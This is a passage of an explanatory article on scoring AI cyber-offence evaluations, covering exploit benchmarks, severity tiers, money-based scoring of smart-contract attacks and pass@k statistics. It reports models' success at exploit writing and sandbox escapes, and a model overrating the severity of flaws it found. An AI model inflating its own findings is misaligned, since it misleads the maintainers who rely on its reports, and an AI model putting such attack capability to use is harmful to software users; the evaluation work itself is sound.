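| Ordinary programs | 12 (2.3%) | 107 (20.6%) | 9 |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 (1.1%) | 38 (20.5%) | 19 |
| Linux kernel | 1 (0.5%) | 12 (6.2%) | 12 |
| All 898 tasks, any flaw | 36 (4.0%) | 226 (25.2%) | 6 |

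Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 separate tasks in three kinds of software, so one or two easy flaws can't explain the result. The ratio of its successes to the older model's is much smaller than in the Firefox test, but it is a better estimate of how much more often the newer model could exploit a flaw that someone else had chosen.

The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that they thought 60–70% of its flaws were exploitable. If 65% were, Opus 4.6 succeeded on about 2.6% of the tasks that were possible and Mythos Preview on about 27%. Both percentages are higher than when all tasks are counted, but the ratio between them is the same.

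Wang and colleagues then reran the tasks each model had succeeded on, this time with the standard defences on. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157 tasks, and Opus 4.6 on none of its 15. If Opus 4.6's exploits had been as likely to keep working as Mythos Preview's, the chance of all 15 failing would have been under 1%. The defences stopped most of the exploits but did not remove the difference between the models.

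The result is only partly independent of Anthropic. University researchers designed the benchmark, with advice from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic ran the attempts by both of its models. Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, but *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account of the benchmark, says that all models had identical prompts. The judge for these attempts was also a Claude model. When the researchers compared its verdicts with those of human experts on 58 exploits, its only two mistakes were accepting exploits of unrelated flaws. The count of exploits by any route, which still rose sixfold, avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the model obtained the secret value.

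The ratio also depends on the time limit, and a shorter test would have understated Mythos Preview's advantage. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes in the first half-hour and then almost stopped, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the second hour.

A low count can understate what a model is capable of. Claude Opus 4.7, which is newer than Opus 4.6, succeeded on only seven tasks. It often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped, after an average of 14 minutes compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. A different instruction or a second attempt might have produced more successes.

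Starting from Opus 4.6 also makes the jump look larger than it was for the field as a whole. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was already available when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, succeeded on 54 tasks. Mythos Preview had about ten times as many successes as Anthropic's previous model but only about three times as many as the best earlier model in the study. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on 120. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. That is a large advance, but it is more consistent with steady progress than a 90-fold jump is.

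### Later models

The Firefox test went from nearly impossible to nearly saturated in about five months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives these results:

| Model | Full exploits in 250 attempts | At least partial control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 131 (52.4%) | 87.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 (88.4%) | 90.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 245 (98.0%) | not stated |

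Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are less than three points apart on partial control but 36 points apart on full exploits. An evaluator who counted any progress as a success would have missed most of the difference. Mythos 5.1 failed only five times, so the test can no longer measure much further improvement.

Scores on ExploitGym are still well below 100%. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 42.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 30.3% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 22.0% for Opus 5. These scores are not directly comparable with the May results. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 13.4% of tasks in the study by Wang and colleagues, but Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* lists its score as 25.95%. Anthropic's September results also use a version with 869 tasks instead of 898.

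Figures reported by Neowin again show a larger gain on the harder test. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, beat the ordinary model by about four points on CyberGym, which is nearly saturated, and by almost 14 on ExploitGym, which is harder.

Newer models have since done well on other kinds of test. According to Kovacs (2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*), Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was better at finding flaws. In December, Constantin (2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, completed the British government's hardest cyber range, a simulated network to attack, in all 12 attempts.

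## Scoring successes by severity

The Firefox test gave one mark for a full exploit and half a mark for partial control, then averaged the marks. In severity-tiered scoring, the evaluator ranks possible outcomes by the harm they would cause or the control they would give, and places each attempt in the tier of the worst outcome it reached. The evaluator then reports the number of attempts in each tier, so a rare but serious success is counted separately from lesser ones.

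### Severity, progress and difficulty

Severity tiers resemble partial credit, but they measure harm rather than progress towards a goal. An agent that completes nine of the ten steps needed to steal a database, then fails at the tenth, may have done no harm. Another agent could do serious harm in one step by deleting the database. The two kinds of scoring agree when each step also gives the attacker something usable. This is often true of software exploits, where a crash can take a service offline, access to memory can expose passwords, and full control allows both.

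Severity also differs from difficulty, which is a property of the task rather than of what an attempt achieved. Xiao, Killian and colleagues compared the two in attacks on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. None of their complexity measures correlated meaningfully with how much money an attack could take. The amount seemed to depend mainly on how much the contract held at the time, so an easy attack could take far more than a hard one.

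### From crashes to full control

Anthropic regularly tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that searches software for crashes. Carlini and colleagues report results for roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where these programs take in outside data. Each model made one attempt per entry point, and Anthropic graded the worst crash it produced from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over which instructions the program runs next.

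| Worst outcome | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 or 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tier 3 or 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Tier 5 (full control) | 0 | 10 |
| Share of entry points with any crash | 3.6% to 3.9% | about 8.7% |
| Share with full control | 0% | 0.14% |

The share of entry points with any crash slightly more than doubled, rising by about five percentage points. Cases of full control rose from zero to ten, each on a separate target with all available fixes installed. Those ten cases account for only 0.14 percentage points of the increase, so a report that gave only the crash rate would have shown an improvement in finding crashes but not the change in full control.

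Opus 4.6 had no successes at tier 5, but it might have had some with more attempts. If the two models had been equally likely to reach tier 5, however, the chance of all ten successes coming from Mythos Preview would have been about one in a thousand.

Mythos Preview found more crashes, which gave it more chances to take control, but it was probably also better at turning crashes into full control, or found flaws that were easier to exploit. If every crash had been equally likely to lead to full control, whichever model found it, there would have been only about a 3% chance of all ten successes coming from Mythos Preview.

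Scoring by tier can also show that models perform similarly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had about the same number of crashes in the two lowest tiers, and each reached tier 3 once.

### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses severity tiers to measure how far models can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and an action. V8's usual defences stay on, including a sandbox that separates the memory used by a web page from the rest of the program.

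The benchmark divides an exploit into 16 capabilities in five tiers. Software checks each capability, with no human or AI judge:

- **Reaching the flaw.** The grader records which lines of code the model's file causes V8 to run.
- **Triggering the flaw.** The grader runs the file on the flawed and repaired versions of V8 and compares what happens.
- **Controlling memory inside the sandbox.** In one check, the grader puts a random number in memory and the exploit must read it back.
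- **Getting outside the sandbox.** The exploit must pass similar checks on memory that the sandbox should protect, or find out where parts of the program are stored.
- **Taking over the program.** The exploit must send the program to a random address chosen by the grader or, for the highest capability, run code of the attacker's own that performs an action the grader has specified.

The grader repeats its checks on exploits three times, with memory arranged differently each time, and gives credit only if all three succeed. This stopped the common shortcut of using a fixed memory address. Of the models' files, 429 contained such an address, and none of them earned credit. But the rule also rejects an exploit that works one time in three, which may be good enough for an attacker who can try again.

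For five of the nine models, the table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the flaw | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 5 |
| Controlled memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
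| Got outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran the attacker's own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest tier barely separates the models. All nine reached at least 38 of the flaws, which is unsurprising because the patch shows where each flaw is. Triggering a flaw separates Haiku 4.5, a small model, from the others but understates the difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview triggered 1.4 times as many flaws as GPT-5.5, controlled memory inside the sandbox on 2.7 times as many, and escaped the sandbox on about ten times as many. The higher tiers show no difference between Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, since neither escaped the sandbox. An evaluator needs the whole range of tiers to compare both weak and strong models.

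Arbitrary code execution, in which attackers run their own code, gives them control of V8's whole process. In a browser, this roughly amounts to taking over a tab. Lee and Brumley also tested a version in which the harness prompted models to continue if they stopped early and to consolidate their work near the end. Cheng and colleagues combined both versions and found that Mythos Preview had achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model in the same harness had achieved it on any. GPT-5.5 did so only with OpenAI's own agent software, on one flaw in Lee and Brumley's study and on two in the public leaderboard results that Cheng and colleagues cite.

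Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two, but their average scores are much closer. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of the 16 capabilities and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51, a ratio of 1.8. Only two of the 16 capabilities are in the top tier, so a model that went from never taking over the program to always doing so would gain at most two points from that tier. Epoch AI charts the average ExploitBench scores, which is reasonable for following general progress but understates changes in the top tier.

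### Two weightings of the same counts

Giving each success points according to its tier and adding them up produces a single score, which is easier to compare than counts in five tiers. However, the choice of points can determine the result.

In ExploitBench, for instance, the extra prompts raised the number of flaws on which Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox from 21 to 27, but lowered the number on which it ran its own code from 18 to 16. Its score rises from 152 to 159 if each tier reached on each flaw earns one point, but falls if only running its own code counts. Differences this small may be due to chance, but a reader who saw only one score would not know that the other moved in the opposite direction.

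A larger example uses numbers close to those from Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, with invented figures where Anthropic gave only a total or a range. It adds an imaginary third model that finds many basic crashes and nothing more severe. The first weighting gives one point for tier 1, two for tier 2, and so on up to five for tier 5. The second makes each tier worth ten times the one below, from one point for tier 1 to 10,000 for tier 5.

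| | Older model | Newer model | Crash-finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 160 | 365 | 1,000 |
| Tier 2 | 100 | 230 | 0 |
| Tier 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Tier 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Score, one to five points** | 363 | 892 | 1,000 |
| **Score, tenfold steps** | 1,260 | 104,965 | 1,000 |

The newer model looks about 2.5 times as capable as the older one under the first weighting and 83 times as capable under the second. The crash-finder ranks first under one weighting and last under the other.

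Both weightings have faults. With one to five points, the ten cases of full control contribute 50 of the newer model's 892 points, the same as 50 basic crashes. Most defenders would not consider the two equally serious. With tenfold steps, each case of full control earns 10,000 points, and the ten cases contribute 95% of the score, so it is little more than a count of tier-5 successes. Gaining or losing one such success by luck would change the score by about eight times the older model's entire score.

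Sometimes the weights don't affect the ranking. Let N₁ be the number of attempts that reached tier 1 or worse, N₂ the number that reached tier 2 or worse, and so on, and let w₁ to w₅ be the points for each tier. The total score is then

score = w₁N₁ + (w₂ − w₁)N₂ + (w₃ − w₂)N₃ + (w₄ − w₃)N₄ + (w₅ − w₄)N₅

If a worse outcome never earns fewer points, none of the terms in brackets is negative. A model with at least as many attempts at or above every tier therefore can't get a lower score under any such weights. In the example, the newer model had 610 attempts at tier 1 or above, compared with 261 for the older one, and 245 at tier 2 or above, compared with 101. It also had more at or above each higher tier, so evaluators can say that it did better, but not by how much. The crash-finder had more attempts than the newer model at tier 1 or above but fewer at or above each higher tier, so which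 of the two scores higher depends on the weights.

The same problem arises when evaluators combine scores from different groups of tasks. In *SQBench*, Sun (2026) tested 27 model configurations on 220 workplace tasks in three groups. The main score gives 60% of the weight to a group that contains 27% of the tasks. By that score, MiMo-V2.5-Pro beat Gemini 3.5 Flash by 44.0% to 40.5%. With every task weighted equally, Gemini won by 39.5% to 34.5%. Sun chose the main weighting in advance and published both scores along with the results for each group. This approach would also suit severity tiers, although Sun's groups differ in the kind of work rather than in severity.

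Separate counts for each severity tier are better than a weighted score when different models lead at different tiers, when the top tier contains only a few successes, or when readers could reasonably choose different weights. All three are common in tests of dangerous abilities. For example, a bank may care about any crash in its payment system, while a browser developer may care mainly about sandbox escapes, and each can look up the relevant count. A single score is useful for ranking many models quickly, or when the outcomes share a unit such as money.

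### Scoring by money taken

SCONE-bench, built by Xiao and colleagues, scores AI agents by the monetary value of what they take from smart contracts. It contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent has an hour to attack each one on a simulated copy of the blockchain.

Counting successful attacks would hide some of the difference between agents. On a contract called FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. Both "solved" the task, but Opus 4.5 found more places where the same flaw let it take money.

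The disadvantage of scoring by money is that one or two high-value contracts can dominate the total. To reduce the chance that models had seen the attacks in training, Xiao and colleagues looked separately at contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. Over a year, the share of these contracts that AI agents could exploit rose from 2% to 56%, or 28-fold, while the money they could take rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million, or 920-fold. Two of the 19 contracts they exploited accounted for 92% of the final total, which would have been about $370,000 without them.

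Cheng and colleagues later ran an updated version with 12 newer contracts and eight attempts at each. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. It exploited all 12 contracts, including one called Makina that no other model exploited. With so few contracts, exploiting just one more could produce a 75% lead in money.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, has the same problem. It collects 541 real attacks on smart contracts. The median attacker made $49,000, but the mean was $2.1 million, and one attack accounted for $513 million of the $1.1 billion total. Agents were tested on 200 of the cases. One score is their total profit. The other is the agent's profit as a share of the original attacker's, capped at 100% for each case and then averaged.

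| Model | Average share of the original profit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | $57.4 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | $25.3 million |
| GLM-5.1 | 25% | $35.0 million |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average share, but GPT-5.5 made more than twice as much money. GLM-5.1 had a much lower average share than GPT-5.4 but made nearly $10 million more. The average share gives small and large contracts the same weight, so it better shows how widely an agent's skill applies. The total is closer to what a thief would care about, but the result on one contract can change it greatly. The cap also gives no credit for taking more than the original attacker did.

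Evaluators can reduce these problems by counting the contracts in severity tiers based on the amount stolen, such as under $10,000, from $10,000 to $1 million, and over $1 million. Publishing the total stolen with and without the largest contract would show how much of it depends on one result.

### How reliable are severity ratings?

A computer can check whether a program crashed or how much money left a simulated account. But when a model searches for new flaws in real software, rating their severity often means judging what an attacker could do with them. The model may make that judgement itself, and the evidence on how accurate such judgements are is mixed.

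Carlini and colleagues give the most favourable result. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the flaws that Mythos Preview reported. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for finding flaws in important software, reports a lower figure from a larger check. Reviewers assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, the two most serious levels. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws, but only 62.4% as flaws of high or critical severity.

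Reviews of published flaws found more overstatement. Help Net Security describes an analysis by the security company Echo of 27 flaws with official identification numbers. The model's rating differed from the independent or maintainers' rating for 14 of them, and was too high for 13 of those. Only one of the eight flaws it rated "critical" kept that rating. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

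These figures don't directly contradict one another, because they cover different findings and different judges. They also depend on which ratings were checked. If a rating at the top of the scale is wrong, it must be too high, so checking mainly the highest ratings will find mostly overstatement. But the maintainers also knew things that are hard to learn from the code. For example, Mythos Preview rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program for managing automated work, as critical. The maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need to have a privileged internal credential to use it.

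Overrating severity distorts the top tier most, just as a faulty verifier distorts low success rates more than high ones. If a model finds 1,000 flaws, of which ten are critical, and wrongly rates 2% of the others as critical, it will report about 30 critical flaws. A second model that found the same flaws and rated them correctly would appear to have found only a third as many critical ones.

Ratings can also be too low. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that seemed impossible to exploit, judging from the source code, because of a standard defence. The defence did not cover that part of the program, and Carlini and colleagues say they noticed this only because the model had tried to write an exploit. The exploit gave anyone who could reach the machine over the internet full control of it.

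Testing what an attacker can achieve is therefore more reliable than predicting it, and the OSS-Fuzz test and ExploitBench both grade what happened when the program ran. Neither accounts for how much the affected software matters. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an attacker crash a machine but do nothing more. The flaw would rank near the bottom of the scale by outcome alone, but an attacker can exploit it remotely and repeatedly on any OpenBSD machine that accepts ordinary internet connections. An evaluator can report both the tier each success reached and a separate estimate of how many people depend on the software.

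## Pass@k: the chance of at least one success in several attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. ExploitBench used this kind of score with k = 3, crediting a model with reaching a stage of an exploit if it got there in at least one of three attempts. Pass@k can make it easy to see the difference between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of success on each attempt.

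If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. For a single task, therefore,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100.

### Origins in code generation

The measure comes from research on systems that write computer programs. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translated line-by-line descriptions of programs into code. It could run up to 100 candidate programs on a few test cases before submitting one. Its success rate was about 25% when it submitted its first choice and 44.7% when it could try up to 100 candidates.

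Chen, Tworek and colleagues applied the idea to separate attempts by a language model in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained to write code, on 164 short programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts per problem, it produced at least one working program for 70.2% of them.

Codex's chances of solving three of those problems in one attempt were 90%, 17% and 0.5%, an average of 36%. With 100 attempts, the formula gives almost certain success on the first two and a 39% chance on the third. The average rises to 80%, mostly because of the second and third problems.

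The settings that work best for one attempt may not work best for 100. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. For one of the smaller Codex models, a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 gave the best pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, so a large set of them is more likely to include a good one. An evaluator who measures p at the best temperature for single attempts, then puts it into the formula, may underestimate what a persistent user could achieve.

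### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

Evaluators have to estimate pass@k from the attempts they can afford. Suppose they make n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. For any k up to n, Chen and colleagues use the estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures.

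For example, suppose a model made 20 attempts, one succeeded, and k is 5. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 attempts, and 11,628 of them leave out the success. The estimate is therefore 1 − 11,628/15,504, or 25%. This equals the 5 in 20 chance that five attempts picked at random include the one success.

Putting the observed success rate of 5% into the first formula gives 22.6%, but this simpler method underestimates pass@k on average. Pass@k rises steeply with p at first and then levels off, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. The bias can be large when successes are rare. If the true success probability is 1%, the true pass@20 is 18.2%. Over many repetitions of a 20-attempt test, the estimate used by Chen and colleagues would average 18.2%, while the simpler method would average 12.1%.

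An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. When k equals n, the estimate for one problem is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether any attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues reduced the noise by making 200 attempts at each problem to estimate pass@100. If every attempt fails, the estimate is 0% for every k, but Milletarì and Kundu point out that the true probability may still be above zero.

### Where pass@k separates two models

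The table shows pass@k for two models attempting the same task. One model has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, and the other has a 1% chance.

| Attempts (k) | 0.1% per attempt | 1% per attempt | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 53.9 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% | 36.8 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.01 |

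The gap is widest, at about 70 points, with around 255 attempts. It then shrinks, and after 10,000 attempts both models are almost certain to have succeeded. Pass@k can therefore hide differences between models too, when k is so large that both score close to 100%.

Pass@k best separates models whose success probabilities are around 1/k. Pass@100 can't distinguish a model that succeeds 10% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time, since both will almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. Models that succeed 0.001% and 0.01% of the time also get similar pass@100 scores, only 0.9 percentage points apart. If evaluators publish the number of attempts and successes for each task, readers can calculate pass@k for the number of attempts that a particular user or attacker could make, up to the number in the test.

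### The same average, different pass@k

An average score doesn't determine pass@k. If a model has a 1% chance of success at each of 100 tasks, its average is 1% and its pass@100 is 63%. If it always completes one task and never completes the other 99, its average is still 1%, but its pass@100 is only 1%. These are the highest and lowest possible values of pass@100 for an average of 1%.

Milletarì and Kundu describe the difference as one of distribution. The full set of a model's success probabilities shows how many tasks it can do reliably, sometimes or almost never. Their agent has success rates of 20% on a common task and 80% on a less common one, and its pass@5 is 75%. An agent with a 35% chance at every task would have the same average success rate but a pass@5 of 88%. Evaluators should therefore calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results, because putting the average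 success rate into the formula would usually give too high an answer.

The observed distribution also contains noise. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success on every task, and an evaluator makes 20 attempts at each. About 36% of the tasks will show no successes, 38% will show one and 26% will show two or more. The results will look like a mixture of impossible, hard and moderately hard tasks, even though all the tasks are equally hard.

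More attempts reduce this noise but can't make up for having too few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu treat the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger population. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

variance = τ² / M + E[p(1 − p)] / (M × N)

where τ² is the variance in success probability between tasks and E means the average over tasks. Increasing N shrinks only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, making the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

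The distribution can also show when a rising average does not reflect more rare successes. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B further training on office work, rewarding it for completing tasks correctly, and its average rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu found no statistically clear difference between the original and further-trained versions at pass@5, and almost no difference at pass@20. The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126, although many of these changes were small enough to be due to chance. The training seems mainly to have made the model more dependable at tasks it could already sometimes complete. But with only 20 attempts per task, the test would probably have missed a rise in success rate from 0.01% to 0.1% on the hardest tasks. Milletarì and Kundu also caution that a model's current pass@k does not limit what it could do after more training.

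### Exponential on each task, a power law on average

On one task, the chance of failing every time falls exponentially as attempts increase. At 1% per attempt, it falls from 37% after 100 attempts to 0.004% after 1,000. Averages over a benchmark often improve much more slowly. Brown and colleagues had found that repeated attempts at mathematics problems roughly followed a power law:

−ln(pass@k) ≈ a × k^−b

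Here a and b are constants for a particular model and benchmark. When pass@k is high, the left side is close to the share of tasks that remain unsolved, so this share shrinks by roughly the same factor each time k increases tenfold.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how exponential improvement on each task can produce a power law overall. Suppose a benchmark has 800 tasks with a 10% chance of success, 400 with a 1% chance, 200 with a 0.1% chance, and so on, with half as many tasks at each step. Making ten times as many attempts solves most of the next group, so the number of unsolved tasks roughly halves, from about 1,040 after ten attempts at each task to 530 after 100 and 260 after 1,000. The number of unsolved tasks in each group falls exponentially, but the total falls more slowly because harder groups remain.

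Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears at large k if and only if the density of tasks with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is close to zero. If every task has a success probability above some positive minimum, the average eventually improves exponentially. If some tasks are impossible, the average levels off below 100%.

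The researchers checked the explanation on Pythia, a family of small open language models, using 10,000 attempts at each of 128 competition mathematics problems. Failure on individual problems fell exponentially as attempts increased, while the averages across problems followed power laws. The table shows points on the curves for the smallest and largest models, calculated from the published values of a and b.

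| Model | a | b | Pass@1 | Pass@100 | Pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 8.026 | 0.194 | 0.03% | 3.7% | 26% |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 4.113 | 0.370 | 1.6% | 47% | 87% |

With one attempt per problem, both models would fail almost all of them, and their scores would differ by less than two percentage points. With 100 attempts, the difference is more than 40 points. It is still large at 10,000 attempts because many of the problems remain very hard for the smaller model.

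The power law describes particular benchmarks, and new ones need not follow it. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest it may appear because designers choose tasks with a spread of difficulty. They also suspect selection bias, since researchers are more likely to be interested in results that form a neat pattern.

### Predicting pass@k for large k

An evaluator may want to know the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at each task but be able to run only ten. The unbiased estimate of pass@k requires at least k attempts per task, so the evaluator has to extrapolate.

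A common way to predict pass@k for large values of k is to calculate it for small values, plot the results on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note that the points on the plot all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and that some are noisier than others. They add that the straight-line pattern, a power law, may appear only at values of k beyond the data, or not at all. In their tests, the straight line often predicted success rates above 100%.

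Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a curve to the distribution of success probabilities and calculate pass@k from it. Their method treats tasks with no observed successes as having probabilities too low for the test to measure. On artificial data with a known exponent b, the error in the estimated exponent was about a tenth as large with their method as with the straight line. Equivalently, their method needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation for similar accuracy. The two methods largely agreed when applied to all the real mathematics data, so the evidence for this saving comes from the artificial data.

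Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this approach consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. The approach sorts tasks into ranges by their observed success rates before fitting a curve, which distorts the fit. Their replacement fits the curve directly to the number of attempts and successes on each task. The curve is a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two numbers.

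They also change which tasks receive the most attempts. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the task with the fewest attempts. Hard tasks therefore get more attempts than easy ones. This makes sense because easy tasks add almost nothing to the uncertainty about pass@1,000. For large samples, the researchers' formula for the best allocation gives the most attempts to tasks with a success probability near 1/(2k), or about one in 2,000 when k is 1,000.

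Kazdan and colleagues tested the methods on recorded attempts at mathematics and competitive programming problems. Each problem had 10,000 attempts, but each method could use only a small sample of them to predict pass@k for values of k up to 1,000. The new method's predictions were the closest to the true values. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods', so its typical error was less than a third as large.

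Even with better statistics, evaluators still have to guess how many tasks are impossible and how many are merely very hard. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success on each of 50 tasks and no chance on another 50. Its pass@1,000 is 50%. If it instead has a 0.1% chance on each of the second 50, its pass@1,000 is 82%. With ten attempts at each task, there is a 61% chance of seeing no successes on the second 50 even in the latter case, so an evaluator probably couldn't tell the two cases apart. A fitted curve will still give a prediction, but the prediction will depend on the assumed shape of the distribution of success rates.

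Giving more attempts to the hard tasks would help in this example, because the evaluator could take them from the easy half. But Kazdan and colleagues found that this had little or no advantage when most of the tasks were hard. This is a serious limit for tests of dangerous abilities, where a model may fail at nearly everything. Their data are also too limited to measure success probabilities below about one in 10,000, and they note that leading developers need predictions for values of k several orders of magnitude higher than those tested.

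### Pass^k: the chance that every attempt succeeds

Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. For a task with success probability p, it is p^k, and the unbiased estimate from c successes in n attempts is C(c, k) / C(n, k). Pass^k is close to zero when successes are rare, but it magnifies differences between low failure rates, as pass@k does for low success rates. For example, success probabilities of 99% and 99.9% look almost the same in an average, but their pass^100 values are 37% and 90%.

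Together, the two measures show much of what an average hides. In the office tasks of Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and an open model called Kimi-K3 had averages too close to separate statistically. Their results on the 507 tasks were nevertheless very different:

| Result of 20 attempts at each task | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks with at least one success | 360 (71.0%) | 476 (93.9%) |
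| Tasks with 20 successes | 231 (45.6%) | 68 (13.4%) |
| Tasks with both successes and failures | 129 (25.4%) | 408 (80.5%) |

GPT-6 Astra either always succeeded or always failed on about three quarters of the tasks. Kimi-K3 completed many more tasks at least once but was much less dependable.

The choice of estimate also affects pass^k. Li and colleagues often use the simpler estimate (c/n)^k, which is too high on average. For example, a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts gets a pass^20 of 36%, although the model failed once. This is why their published pass^20 for Qwen3.8-27B is 10.93%, even though the model succeeded on all 20 attempts at only 38 tasks, or 7.5%. They chose the simpler estimate because the unbiased one gives zero to every task with fewer than k successes, so it can't distinguish between models on hard tasks.

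### When pass@k overstates what a model can do

Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise a success. Chen and colleagues compare it to having an oracle that already knows the tests and picks the best attempt. They tested a version of Codex that had extra training on correct programs. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100 attempts when the tests identified a working program. When they instead chose the program whose words had the highest average probability under the model, only 44.5% of the problems were solved, so most of the benefit of repeated attempts was lost.

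An unreliable verifier can inflate pass@k. If it wrongly accepts one failed attempt in 1,000, a model that can't solve the task will have a measured pass@1,000 of 63%. Evaluators therefore need to check the successes by hand or with a stricter test, especially when k is large.

Pass@k can also reward guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing gives a pass@10 of 94%. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing gives a pass@1,000 of 63%. Some of the Pythia models' successes may have been lucky guesses, since competition mathematics problems often have short numerical answers. Evaluators can compare the model with random guessing over the same number of attempts. They can also use tasks that are almost impossible to complete by guessing, such as writing an exploit that reads a random secret, or solving problems from FrontierMath, a harder mathematics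 benchmark whose answers are large numbers or complex mathematical objects.

Pass@k ignores the price of each attempt and any harm done by failed attempts. Li and colleagues restore the company's records before every attempt, but a real business can't always do so. On average across the models, about 10% of failed attempts failed mainly because the agent changed the records incorrectly. On a live system, the agent's next attempt would start from those damaged records, and an eventual success might leave the earlier mistakes in place.

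For an attacker, a failed attempt may raise an alarm. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, is caught with probability d, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. The chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + d)

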